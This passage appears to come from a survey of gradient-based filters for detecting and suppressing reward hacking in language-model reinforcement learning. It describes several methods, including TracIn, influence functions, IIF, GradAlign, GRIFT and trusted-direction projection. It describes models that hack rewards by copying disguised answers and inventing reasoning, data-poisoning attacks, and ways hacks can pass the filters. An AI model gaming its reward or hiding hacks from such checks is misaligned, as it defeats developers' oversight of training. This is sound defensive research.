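Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, turn this one-step prediction into an influence score for a whole training run. Their method, TracIn, adds up the dot products from every step that used the sample. With batches of $b$ samples, the influence of training sample $z$ on a test sample $z'$ is

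$$I(z,z') = \sum_{t} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\; g_t(z)\cdot g_t(z')$$

where $g_t(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$ at step $t$, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at that step, and the sum covers only the steps whose batch included $z$. A positive score means that the sample reduced the test loss. Because replaying every step is impractical, the usual version uses a few saved copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, and adds up the dot products at those points. It costs one gradient per sample per checkpoint.

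The derivation assumes small steps and plain gradient descent. Other optimisers move the parameters differently, so they need a different formula. The checkpoint version also assumes that training used each sample once between checkpoints, at a constant learning rate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that relying on selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

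TracIn is mainly a tool for explaining a finished model, but Garima and colleagues point out that it can also score samples that were never in the training data. The score then estimates the effect that training on the sample would have had at each checkpoint. A filter needs only the latest checkpoint, so the calculation reduces to the first-order score.

Scoring each sample by its own gradient also avoids a problem with leave-one-out tests, which can miss a harmful sample when near copies of it remain. The dot product scores each copy separately, so 20 rollouts with the same hack would all get similar scores.

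To test TracIn, Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, to the wrong label that a trained model scored highest. They then ranked the images by self-influence, which is an image's TracIn score when it is also the test sample. The first 20% of this ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, while the first 20% of the rankings from two other methods contained less than half. But self-influence doesn't compare samples with a trusted reference. It is high for samples that are unusual for the model, so it would also be high for the first honest solution to a hard problem.

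### Influence functions

An influence function estimates a sample's long-run effect by predicting where the parameters would end up if developers gave the sample slightly more weight and trained until the loss stopped falling. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s. Hampel published a paper on it in 1974, and in 1977 Cook began studying how single data points affect a fitted model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method to neural networks.

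Let $R(\theta)$ be the average training loss and $\hat\theta$ the parameters that minimise it, so that $\nabla R(\hat\theta)=0$. Adding a small weight $\epsilon$ to sample $z$ shifts the minimum by some amount $\Delta$. At the new minimum, the total gradient is again zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta+\Delta) + \epsilon\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta+\Delta) = 0$$

For a small shift, the first term is about $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, a table of how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter moves. The second is about $\epsilon\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$. Solving for the shift gives $\Delta\approx-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$, and the reference loss changes by

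$$-\epsilon\,\nabla\ell_{\text{ref}}(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

Setting $\epsilon$ to $1/n$ adds one copy of the sample to a dataset of $n$, and setting it to $-1/n$ removes one. The only differences from the first-order score are the step size and the inverse Hessian, which shrinks a sample's effect in directions where changing the parameters would sharply raise the loss on the other data.

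This can reverse the filter's decision. In the two-parameter example, suppose the other data constrain the first parameter ten times as strongly as the second, so that $H$ has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The third sample, $(3,2)$, then scores $2\times 3/10 + (-1)\times 2/1 = -1.4$ instead of 4, so the filter would reject it. In the long run, training on the other data would undo most of the helpful change to the first parameter but less of the harmful change to the second.

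The derivation requires a smooth, bowl-shaped loss and parameters exactly at its lowest point. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, because many parameter settings can fit the data equally well and training usually stops early. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) therefore replace the Hessian with an approximation that always has an inverse. The score then predicts the effect of training on the sample under a penalty for moving far from the model's current parameters and outputs. They expect this to miss large reorganisations inside a model, such as the formation of complex circuits, and learning a new skill or hack might involve such changes.

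The formula can also help an attacker. Koh and Liang used it to find tiny changes to training images that would make a classifier confuse dogs and fish. They flipped the prediction for 57% of the 591 test images they targeted by altering just one of the 1,800 training images for each, in a way people could not see. Altering ten per target flipped all but one. Such a sample would probably get past a filter whose reference contained nothing like the target, as the focused spam attack got past RONI.

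### Making the scores affordable

For $n$ samples and $p$ parameters, building and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations. For Qwen3-4B, the Hessian would have about $1.6\times10^{19}$ entries. Koh and Liang avoid building it by using an iterative method to compute the product of the inverse Hessian and the reference gradient. They then take the dot product of this vector with each sample's gradient, which takes about as much computation per sample as the first-order score. However, computing the vector can take thousands of iterations, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

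Grosse and colleagues replaced these iterations with an approximation called EK-FAC, which made influence functions practical for a language model with 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and describes its curvature with two small tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, plus a correction for each parameter. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and so a million parameters, EK-FAC stores about three million numbers, while the full Hessian would have a trillion entries.

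The sample gradients still have to be computed, and doing this for a model's whole training corpus would take as much compute as the original training. This is less of a problem for a filter that runs during training, because training has to process each batch anyway, although separating the samples' gradients takes some extra compute. The filter would probably also have to refit EK-FAC as the model changed.

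Several methods represent gradients with fewer numbers. Grosse and colleagues compress each reference gradient to 32 pairs of vectors per table of parameters, with negligible error in the scores. For the layer above, that is 64,000 numbers instead of a million. Garima and colleagues multiply every gradient by the same random matrix, which produces much shorter vectors whose dot products match those of the full gradients on average. Developers can also use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of trainable parameters to a fixed model, and score samples using only the gradients of those parameters.

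### Weighting samples by their scores

A filter does not have to choose between keeping a sample and rejecting it. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, set each sample's weight in proportion to its dot product with the gradient on a small clean dataset:

$$w_i = \frac{\max(\nabla\ell_{\text{ref}}\cdot\nabla\ell_i,\,0)}{\sum_j \max(\nabla\ell_{\text{ref}}\cdot\nabla\ell_j,\,0)}$$

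Samples with negative scores get no weight, and the others share a total weight of 1. If every score is negative, the whole batch gets no weight. The program recalculates the weights for every batch, so a sample that is harmful early in training can get weight later. This makes training take about three times as long.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, apply a similar rule to federated learning. The server trains on a small clean dataset of its own, usually 100 examples, and compares the resulting update $g_0$ with each device's update $g_i$. It measures only how well their directions agree, using the cosine of the angle between them:

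$$g = \frac{\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i}{\sum_i T_i}, \qquad T_i = \max\left(\frac{g_i\cdot g_0}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert},\,0\right)$$

The factor $\lVert g_0\rVert/\lVert g_i\rVert$ gives every update the same length as the server's, so an attacker cannot dominate the average by sending a huge one. The three samples from the earlier example would get these weights:

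| Sample gradient | Plain average | Reject if negative | Ren and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| $(-1,3)$ | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(3,2)$ | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.36 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, the plain average lowers the reference loss by 0.03, rejecting the second sample lowers it by 0.30, and Ren and colleagues' weights lower it by 0.33. Their rule gives more weight to $(3,2)$ because its gradient is longer, while FLTrust gives more weight to $(1,0)$ because its direction agrees better with the reference. Using direction alone is safer if large gradients tend to come from attacks or hacks, but it removes the extra influence a rare success gets from its large gradient.

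Ren and colleagues tested their sample weights on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong. When the errors were random, their method raised accuracy from 68% to 87%, but random weights reached 86%, so knowing which samples were bad hardly mattered. It mattered much more when all the wrong labels named the same class, where random weights reached only 70% and their method again reached 87%, using 100 clean images. Training normally and then fine-tuning on those clean images came close, at 83%, or 85% if the normal training stopped early. Reward hacking is more like the second kind of error, since a loophole repeatedly rewards the same wrong behaviour.

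Another experiment by Ren and colleagues concerns false rejection. A high loss can mean that a label is wrong or that a correct example is rare, and a filter that uses only the loss cannot distinguish the two. They trained a classifier to distinguish handwritten fours from nines when nines outnumbered fours by up to 200 to 1. At the most extreme ratio, their method's error rate rose by only about two percentage points, while the alternatives did far worse. The reference set had only 10 images, but it was balanced between the two digits. The result shows that a gradient filter can protect rare samples when its reference set includes examples of the same kind, but developers cannot guarantee that it will include examples of a solution nobody has thought of.

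FLTrust's clean dataset was also too small to train a good model by itself. On handwritten digits, a model trained on those 100 images alone had an error rate of 21%. When the server used the images to weight updates from 100 devices, 20 of them malicious, the error rate was at most 6%, even against an attack designed for FLTrust. Plain averaging reached 28% under one of the attacks. Without any attack, FLTrust's error rate was slightly higher than that of plain averaging, at 5% compared with 4% on the digits and 18% compared with 16% on CIFAR-10.

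Setting negative scores to zero was essential. When Cao and colleagues used them as negative weights, the error rate rose to 28% with no attack and to at least 90% under every attack they tried. Ren and colleagues also exclude negative weights, because training to increase a sample's loss is usually unstable.

### Suppressing toxic text

Language model developers have mostly tried influence scores on fixed datasets. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) used them to stop models from learning to write toxic text. They first computed each document's influence on a set of toxic completions, removed the most influential documents from a billion-token dataset, and retrained the small model Pythia-160M from scratch. This worked badly. Removing up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model 21% worse on a standard measure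 of how well it predicts text.

They changed three things. First, they subtracted the average gradient for harmless completions from the one for toxic completions, because the highest-scoring documents were often full of ordinary words and punctuation that help the model predict any text. Second, they scored individual tokens (words or word fragments) so that one toxic sentence would not get a whole long document flagged. Third, they kept the flagged tokens and trained the model to make them less likely. They limited this penalty to 2% of all tokens, starting with documents that had many high-scoring tokens, and also penalized the tokens next to the high-scoring ones.

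In the main test, each model wrote 25 completions for each of up to 10,000 prompts. With ordinary training, Pythia-1B produced at least one toxic completion for 59% of prompts. Removing documents flagged by a toxicity classifier lowered this to 36%, and IF-Guide lowered it to 6.5%. Across four models, IF-Guide reduced this rate by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4. It also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, and Pythia-1B's accuracy on a test of predicting a passage's last word fell from 51% to 46%. When Coalson and colleagues applied the same penalty while fine-tuning models that had already finished their main training, toxicity fell almost as much and the loss of quality was negligible.

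These numbers probably overstate the benefit, because the classifier used to measure toxicity in the main test was also used to select the toxic examples for the reference. With a second classifier, which detects subtler toxicity such as stereotypes, the measured reduction for Pythia-1B was only 2.4-fold. The two classifiers measure different things, but a filter may well work best on the kind of harm in its reference examples.

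The reference in IF-Guide consists mainly of bad examples, so developers can build one without knowing every form of good behaviour. For reward hacking, they could take the gradient for known hacks and subtract the gradient for honest solutions to the same problems. This would probably reject fewer unfamiliar solutions than comparing each sample with a fixed set of good solutions, but it could miss unfamiliar hacks.

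Scoring a billion tokens with the billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-1B would take 145 hours on one high-end chip. Scoring them with the smaller Pythia-160M and some technical shortcuts took 7.5 hours, and the scores worked nearly as well for training the larger models.

### Pruning preference and reasoning data

Filtering could also prevent some reward hacking earlier, by improving the reward itself. Many developers train a reward model on pairs of responses where people have marked the better one, and mistakes in this data can become loopholes in the reward. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) tried to remove harmful pairs from a dataset of about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. They trained Llama-3.2-1B with LoRA, estimated each pair's influence on 100 validation pairs, removed the worst pairs and retrained the model.

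Removing 10% of the pairs gave the best result, a 1.5% gain in accuracy, which was not statistically significant on a test set of 1,000. To save computation, the experiment also had the model judge each summary without the text it summarised. This makes the experiment a weak test of whether pruning helps real reward models.

The same study also compared scoring methods. The plain dot product, without the inverse Hessian, was better than the influence function at finding helpful pairs. Removing the 30% of pairs it rated most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance. But the dot product was only about as good as random selection at finding harmful pairs. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that curvature matters more for harmful samples, which go against most of the other data. If this pattern holds elsewhere, the score that takes the least compute is weakest at finding harmful samples,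 which is the main purpose of a filter.

Pruning can also target mistakes that fine-tuning introduces. Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on worked solutions to maths problems, then identified which test problems it had learned to solve and which it could no longer solve. They removed 10% of the training solutions, choosing ones that contributed little to the new successes and much to the new failures, and repeated the fine-tuning. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was 81.1%, compared with 77.2% after training on all the solutions. But removing a random 10% gave 78.4%, and each result came from a single training run, so part of the gain could be chance.

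Humane and colleagues found no consistent benefit when they used the pruned dataset to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a model from a different family. Toxic text may harm any model that learns from it, which would explain why IF-Guide's scores transferred better. Whether a worked solution is useful probably depends more on what the model can already do. A model's abilities change throughout reinforcement learning, so a filter may have to keep recalculating its scores.

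## Filtering reinforcement learning rollouts by their gradients

The gradient scores in the previous section mostly applied to fixed datasets. In reinforcement learning, each rollout changes the model through the update, and the changed model then produces different rollouts. Gradients cannot capture this later change in rollouts because randomly sampling a response is not a smooth function of the parameters. Gradient filters for rollouts therefore predict only how a rollout changes the model, and they recalculate their scores as the model changes.

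Three of these filters use similar scores but compute their reference gradients from different data. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Iterative Influence-Based Filtering (IIF), which uses the current rollouts and their proxy rewards. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) presents Influence-Guided PPO, which uses solutions that people prefer. GradAlign, from Yang and colleagues, uses the model's attempts at a small set of trusted problems.

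| Filter | What it scores | What the reference gradient would increase | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIF | One action, or one whole response from a language model | Proxy reward on the current batch | Everything except the most negative scores |
| Influence-Guided PPO | One rollout | The probability of human-preferred solutions | Positive scores, weighted by score |
| GradAlign | One problem | Accuracy on trusted problems | The best-scoring 5% or 25% |

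### Using the current rollouts as the reference

IIF works with PPO, which stores each action $a$ together with the situation $s$ and an estimated advantage $\hat A$. After collecting a batch of $n$ such records, the algorithm computes the gradient of

$$f(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \hat A_j \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j)$$

This function rises when the policy makes better-than-expected actions more likely and worse-than-expected ones less likely. A record's score is the dot product of $\nabla f$ and the record's gradient of the PPO objective. Training increases both $f$ and the PPO objective, so a positive score predicts that the record will help. The algorithm discards a fixed share of the records with negative scores, starting with the lowest, and trains on the rest. *RL-IF* (2026) notes that the score measures influence only within one fixed batch.

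Hu and colleagues tested IIF in six simulated environments, including a driving task and a walking robot. IIF needed 20% to 67% fewer training rounds than ordinary PPO to reach the same performance, while discarding a similar share of records at random made training worse. Discarding every record with a negative score usually removed too many, which Hu and colleagues suggest is because the effects of records do not simply add up. Discarding 50% of these records worked best in three environments, 12.5% in two and 6.25% for the walking robot. They chose the share for each environment after trying several, so the results are somewhat optimistic for a developer who has to choose in advance.

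They also trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier to calculate the reward. IIF discarded about half of the responses, which shortened a training round from 88 seconds to 45, including two seconds to calculate the scores. Training converged to a higher reward in about a quarter of the usual time. Toxicity was also lower on different prompts and according to a second classifier, so the model had not just learned the quirks of the first one.

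In FrozenLake, where an agent must cross a small grid without falling into holes, the records with the lowest IIF scores were often moves away from the goal with a positive advantage, or moves towards it with a negative one. Hu and colleagues compared these advantages with more accurate estimates, averaged over many runs, and found that many had the wrong sign, which is the kind of error IIF filters out. Filtering directly on the mismatch between the advantages and the averaged estimates worked about as well as IIF in FrozenLake. It did worse than ordinary PPO in a larger grid, where the averages were unreliable because the agent rarely revisited the same situation.

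IIF therefore removes records whose advantage estimates are wrong about how much proxy reward an action brings. But when an agent successfully hacks the reward, the action does bring proxy reward, so its positive advantage is accurate.

### Why a proxy-based reference tends to endorse a hack

The formulas lead to the same conclusion. At the start of a round, the policy is still the one that collected the batch, so PPO's limit on changes has no effect yet. Leaving aside the separate loss for PPO's value estimates, the gradient of record $i$ is $g_i = \hat A_i\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$, and $\nabla f$ is the average of these gradients over the batch. The score is then

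$$I_i = g_i\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert g_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{j\neq i} g_i\cdot g_j\Big)$$

IIF scores each record by how well its gradient aligns with the batch average, which includes that record. Random reward errors push the policy in unrelated directions, so they mostly cancel out in the average, and the filter can remove the records that push against it. A hack that succeeds repeatedly pushes the policy in roughly the same direction each time, so its effect remains in the average.

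Suppose that a share $q$ of the records use the same hack and have the same gradient $h$, and that the gradients of the other records average to $u$. Each hack then scores

$$I_{\text{hack}} = q\lVert h\rVert^2 + (1-q)\,h\cdot u$$

If training on the other records makes the hack neither more nor less likely, $h\cdot u$ is zero and the score is positive however rare the hack is. If it makes the hack slightly less likely, the filter may reject the hack while it is rare. With $h$ and $u$ both of length 1 and $h\cdot u=-0.1$, the score is $1.1q-0.1$, which becomes positive once the hack makes up more than about 9% of the batch. A rare success usually has a large advantage, which makes $h$ longer. If $h$ is three times as long and points in the same direction, the threshold falls to about 3%.

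For example, suppose raising the first of two parameters makes the model better at honest solutions and raising the second makes it more likely to hack. The batch of ten rollouts below has an average gradient of $(0.5, 0.6)$. For comparison, the last column uses $(1,-0.5)$ as the gradient of the intended reward.

| Rollouts | Gradient of each | Score against the batch average | Score against the intended reward |
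|---|---|---|---|
| 6 honest solutions | $(1,0)$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 hacks | $(0,2)$ | 1.2 | −1 |
| 1 rollout with a wrong reward | $(-1,0)$ | −0.5 | −1 |

The proxy-based filter removes only the rollout with the wrong reward. This raises the honest part of the average update from 0.5 to 0.67, but it also raises the hacking part from 0.6 to 0.67, so the model learns both honest behavior and hacking more efficiently.

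When the advantages are accurate, $\nabla f$ estimates the gradient of expected proxy reward. The score therefore covers only the first of Opryshko and colleagues' two conditions for a reward-hacking update.

Hu and colleagues argue that their reference is reliable as long as PPO is making progress. In the driving task, for example, filtering reduced performance in a round when ordinary PPO was getting worse. But reward hacking looks like progress when measured by the proxy reward, so PPO would not appear to be getting worse. IIF would not necessarily accelerate hacking, since honest rollouts might oppose a particular hack strongly enough to keep its score negative, but developers cannot rely on this kind of reference to detect hacking.

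### Using human-preferred solutions as the reference

Influence-Guided PPO keeps the proxy reward out of the reference. Developers collect a validation set $D$ of problems with solutions that people prefer, including the reasoning as well as the final answer. They then calculate how the current model would have to change to make these solutions more likely. The score of rollout $z_i$ is

$$s_i = \nabla \ell_{\text{PPO}}(z_i;\theta)\cdot\nabla\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right)$$

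In each round, the model writes eight responses to each of 64 questions. The filter drops responses with negative scores and weights the others in proportion to their scores, as Ren and colleagues do, but scales the weights to average 1.

Shu and colleagues chose PPO because removing a rollout in GRPO changes the advantages of the other rollouts in its group, so the rollout's own gradient less reliably predicts the effect of removing it.

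They trained five models with one to eight billion parameters on maths, physics and everyday reasoning. Influence-Guided PPO did significantly better than the alternatives in 36 of the 45 comparisons in their main test. With LLaMA-3-8B on the school maths problems in GSM8K, 68% of responses were correct, compared with 56% for ordinary PPO. The advantage was smaller when they took the most common of several answers to each question (75% compared with 71%). Dropping half of the rollouts at random did worse than Influence-Guided PPO, and so did using the filter without the weights. Ordinary PPO did not use the validation solutions, so some of the gain may come from the extra information in them.

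The result more relevant to reward hacking is that, among rollouts with correct answers, those the filter dropped had flawed reasoning more often than those it kept. Shu and colleagues had GPT-4o check correct maths rollouts for mistaken logic, nonsense, and skipped essential steps. Depending on the model, it found a flaw in 25% to 41% of the rollouts the filter dropped and 11% to 22% of those it kept. The proxy reward could not have distinguished flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, because it was based only on the outcome.

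But GPT-4o found no flaw in 59% to 75% of the dropped rollouts with correct answers. Some of these may have been redundant. As a model masters a task, the scores cluster around zero, and small differences decide whether a rollout gets dropped. Almost all the flaws in the rollouts the filter kept were skipped steps. A solution with a few steps missing still resembles a complete one, so increasing its probability probably makes the human solutions more likely too. A hack written up as an ordinary solution could pass the filter for the same reason.

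The filter also ends training when no rollout in the batch has a positive score. Shu and colleagues consider this an advantage because it saves computation, though it could end training too early, when the model has learned all it can from the human solutions but could still discover better ones.

### Using trusted problems as the reference

GradAlign computes its reference gradient from the model's own attempts at validation problems, so it does not need written solutions. The model attempts each problem several times, and the rewards determine which attempts the reference gradient should make more likely. The gradient $g_p$ of a problem $p$ is the ordinary GRPO gradient, averaged over the rollouts on that problem, and the reference gradient $G$ is the average of $g_p$ over the validation problems. Each training problem gets the score $\cos(g_p, G)$, which ignores the length of the gradients.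 In the standard setting, the filter scores 5,120 candidate problems and keeps the best 1,280. The model trains on these for ten steps, and then the filter computes a new reference gradient and scores new candidates. Filtering adds about 65% to the training computation, so unlike IIF, GradAlign does not save time in each round.

There is a mathematical reason to ignore gradient length. Yang and colleagues prove that, when all rewards are 0 or 1, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation changes the length of a problem's expected gradient but not its direction. With more than two possible rewards, the direction can change too. Gradient length can also mislead a filter when someone has tampered with the training data. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) reports that under GRPO, gradient length depends on how many groups contain mixed rewards, and that planted samples create such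 groups.

To test the filter with unreliable rewards, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths problems. For half of them, they replaced the real reward with a coin flip that had nothing to do with the model's answer. The validation problems came from a 2022 mathematics competition, and the test used later and partly harder competitions. They compared GradAlign with random selection and two other rules:

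| Rule for choosing problems | Corrupted share at the start | Corrupted share after 100 steps | Test accuracy after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 17.8% | 29.9% | 44.4% |
| Gradients that agree within the training set | 33.5% | 47.5% | 39.1% |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 37.2% |
| Success rate closest to 50% | 81.8% | 87.1% | 15.2% |

The common rule of choosing problems of medium difficulty failed badly because problems with coin-flip rewards succeed half the time and so appear to be of medium difficulty. The second rule in the table, which has no outside reference, much like IIF, removed some of the noise at first but hardly any after 100 steps. GradAlign did much better throughout, although its selection also became less accurate over time.

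Yang and colleagues explain that problems with wrong rewards usually have gradients almost at right angles to the reference, which gives them low scores. This explanation fits rewards assigned by coin flip, which reinforce no particular behaviour. But a loophole repeatedly rewards the same behaviour, so its gradient has a consistent direction, and its score depends on whether the reference points in a similar direction.

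If the loophole exists only in the training problems, for example because they accidentally include the answers, the model cannot exploit it on the validation problems, so GradAlign would probably rank the affected problems below those that teach honest solving. But a loophole in the grading affects both sets, so the reference gradient would also push the model towards exploiting it. In these experiments, such a loophole could be a phrase that fooled the language model grading the answers.

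The scores are also noisy. When Yang and colleagues estimated them twice from separate sets of rollouts, the correlation between the two estimates was 0.30 with 32 rollouts per problem, 0.49 with 128, and 0.79 with 512. Such scores may be good enough for choosing a quarter of the problems, but they are a poor basis for a firm decision about any single problem.

Another GradAlign experiment shows how strongly the reference affects what a model learns. About 12% of the training problems were number puzzles called Countdown, and the validation set contained only these puzzles. GradAlign kept 5% of the problems, and 93% of its first selection were Countdown puzzles. Accuracy on the puzzles reached 34%, compared with 10% for random selection, and ten validation problems worked almost as well as 100. This is useful for teaching one skill, but a developer who also wanted the other skills would count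 most of the rejected problems as false rejections.

None of the three papers tests its filter against a reward with a deliberate loophole. The closest test uses coin-flip rewards, which a model cannot learn to exploit.

### Sorting gradients into honest and hacking clusters

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, did plant loopholes. They studied hacks that are hard to recognise from the text, because the model takes the answer from a hint and then writes plausible reasoning that appears to lead to it. Their method, GRIFT, has no reference gradient. It sorts responses into two groups by their gradients and asks an expert which group is hacking:

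1. Choose the five layers of the model where its internal representation of the text changes most.
2. Add small LoRA adapters to those layers and compute the gradient of $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for each response $y$, using only the adapters' parameters. The reward plays no part in this.
3. Compress each gradient to 1,024 numbers with a random matrix and scale it to length 1. The result is the response's fingerprint.
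4. Divide the fingerprints into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre and recalculates the centres.
5. Have the expert label the 16 responses nearest each centre. The cluster with more honest examples becomes the honest one.

Let $d^+$ and $d^-$ be a response's squared distances from the honest and hacking centres. Its hacking score is

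$$S = \frac{e^{-d^-}}{e^{-d^+}+e^{-d^-}}$$

For example, a response with $d^+=0.9$ and $d^-=0.5$ gets a score of 0.60. The 32 labels are the trusted reference here. In the experiments, GPT-5.3 replaced the expert and was not told what the loophole was.

The maths and programming prompts contained the correct answer in disguise, for example as a problem ID. To find out which responses used it, Wang and colleagues replaced it with a wrong answer and counted a response as honest only if the model still solved the problem. The logic problems had no hint, but the model could guess because they were multiple choice. For these problems, GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning supported the answer.

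The detection metric was the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged responses that are real cases of hacking with the share of real cases that the method finds. One comparison method, TRACE, cuts the model's reasoning short and checks whether it can already give the rewarded answer. The other was a language model that read the response and judged whether it involved hacking.

| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | Language model reading the text |
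|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, early in training | 67–77% | at most 53% | at most 43% |
| Code | about 80% | about 60% | about 10% |
| Logic | about 80% | about 60% | about 40% |

The text monitors were Qwen2.5 models with 72 billion parameters, or 32 billion for code. These are weak by current standards, so the comparison does not show that gradients beat the best text monitors. Other results suggest that gradients contain information that simpler measurements miss. Clustering the model's internal activity instead of its gradients gave scores of 61% to 66% on the maths problems, and response length had no predictive value.

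On the maths problems, GRIFT's F1 score fell from 67% at training step 15 to 16% at step 20, when 92% of responses were hacks. K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, so it split the hacks between the two clusters instead of isolating the few honest responses. Wang and colleagues argue that late detection matters less in practice. However, the same tendency could make the first few hacks hard to find at the start of training, when nearly all responses are honest.

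The cluster labeled honest can also contain many hacks. On the programming problems, GPT-5.3 classified at least 94% of that cluster's central examples as honest, but changing the hint showed that only 55% to 59% of the whole cluster was honest. The clustering did partly separate honest rollouts from hacks, since the other cluster was about 9% honest, but a filter that kept every rollout in the cluster labeled honest would have kept many hacks.

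To test whether this was good enough to improve a model, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with the loophole present and stopped before hacking dominated. The model then answered all the training problems again. They kept the responses with correct answers, used one of several filters to select among them, and trained the model to imitate the selected responses. The table gives the share of test problems the model solved honestly.

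| Training | BigMath | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without a loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with the loophole | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Model at the point where they stopped | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Imitating a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Imitating the TRACE selection | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Imitating the GRIFT selection | 37.1% | 23.3% |

On BigMath, the set of maths problems, 88% of the responses GRIFT selected were honest, compared with 71% for TRACE. On code, GRIFT was the only filter that left the model better than it was when reinforcement learning stopped. Logic accuracy rose from 45.6% to 53.5% with GRIFT and to 48.3% with random selection.

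GRIFT undid some of the damage, but most of it remained. It closed 37% of the gap to loophole-free training on BigMath and 22% on code. The filtering began only after reinforcement learning had ended, when the model had already learned some hacking. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well GRIFT would work as a filter on every update, when the clusters would shift as the model changed and would need new labels each time.

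### Editing the update instead of refusing the sample

These filters can only accept, reject or rescale a sample's gradient as a whole. In the two-parameter example of the previous section, the first component of the sample gradient $(3,2)$ was helpful and the second was harmful. A filter that could remove only the second component would keep the helpful one.

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces trusted-direction projection, a method meant to reduce reward hacking. It builds on the observation that training moved a model's parameters in a less consistent direction when the model hacked its reward. Deng and colleagues subtracted the model's original parameters from its current ones and found the main direction of change in each table of parameters. In a run without hacking, the main directions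 at steps 20 and 80 had an average similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. In a run with hacking, the average was about 0.2 lower, and the similarity in some layers was below 0.1.

The method first trains the model for a few steps on clean worked examples. For each table of parameters, it takes the resulting change and uses singular value decomposition to split it into separate directions, ordered by how much of the change they account for. Let $U$ contain the $K$ largest directions on the output side of the table, and $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_K$ their sizes. During reinforcement learning, the method replaces every gradient $G$ with

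$$G_{\parallel} = U\Lambda U^{\top}G, \qquad \Lambda = \text{diag}\left(\frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j\sigma_j},\dots,\frac{\sigma_K}{\sum_j\sigma_j}\right)$$

The product $U^{\top}G$ measures how far the gradient points along each trusted direction, $\Lambda$ gives more weight to the larger directions, and $U$ turns the result back into an update. This removes every part of the gradient outside the trusted directions. If clean training had moved only the first parameter in the example above, the gradient $(3,2)$ would become $(3,0)$.

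*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no clean run. Gradient regularization penalises the size of the gradient, which steers training towards behaviour whose reward changes little when the parameters change. In a test where a weak language model judged the answers, it raised true accuracy on GSM8K from 1.9% to 67.8%. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could also favour a hack whose reward is equally stable, whereas projection would block any hack outside the trusted directions.

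Deng and colleagues compared the two on BigMath, with the same kind of leaked answers and the same Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct model as in the GRIFT experiments. They also tested sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), another method that favours stable solutions. The table gives the true reward, which they measured without the loophole. An epoch is one pass through the training problems.

| Method | Highest true reward | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
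|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The model's peak performance was similar with and without projection, but with projection it lasted. Under ordinary training, the model had lost all of its true reward by the end of the second epoch, and developers who see only the proxy reward would not know when to stop.

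Using fewer directions gave stronger protection. Ordinary training reached a proxy reward of about 0.9, which indicated hacking, within roughly 50 steps. The model stayed below that level for 200 steps with five or ten directions, and for all 400 steps with one. Some of the delay may be due to slower learning, because the projection also shortens the gradient and the comparison did not include ordinary training at a lower learning rate.

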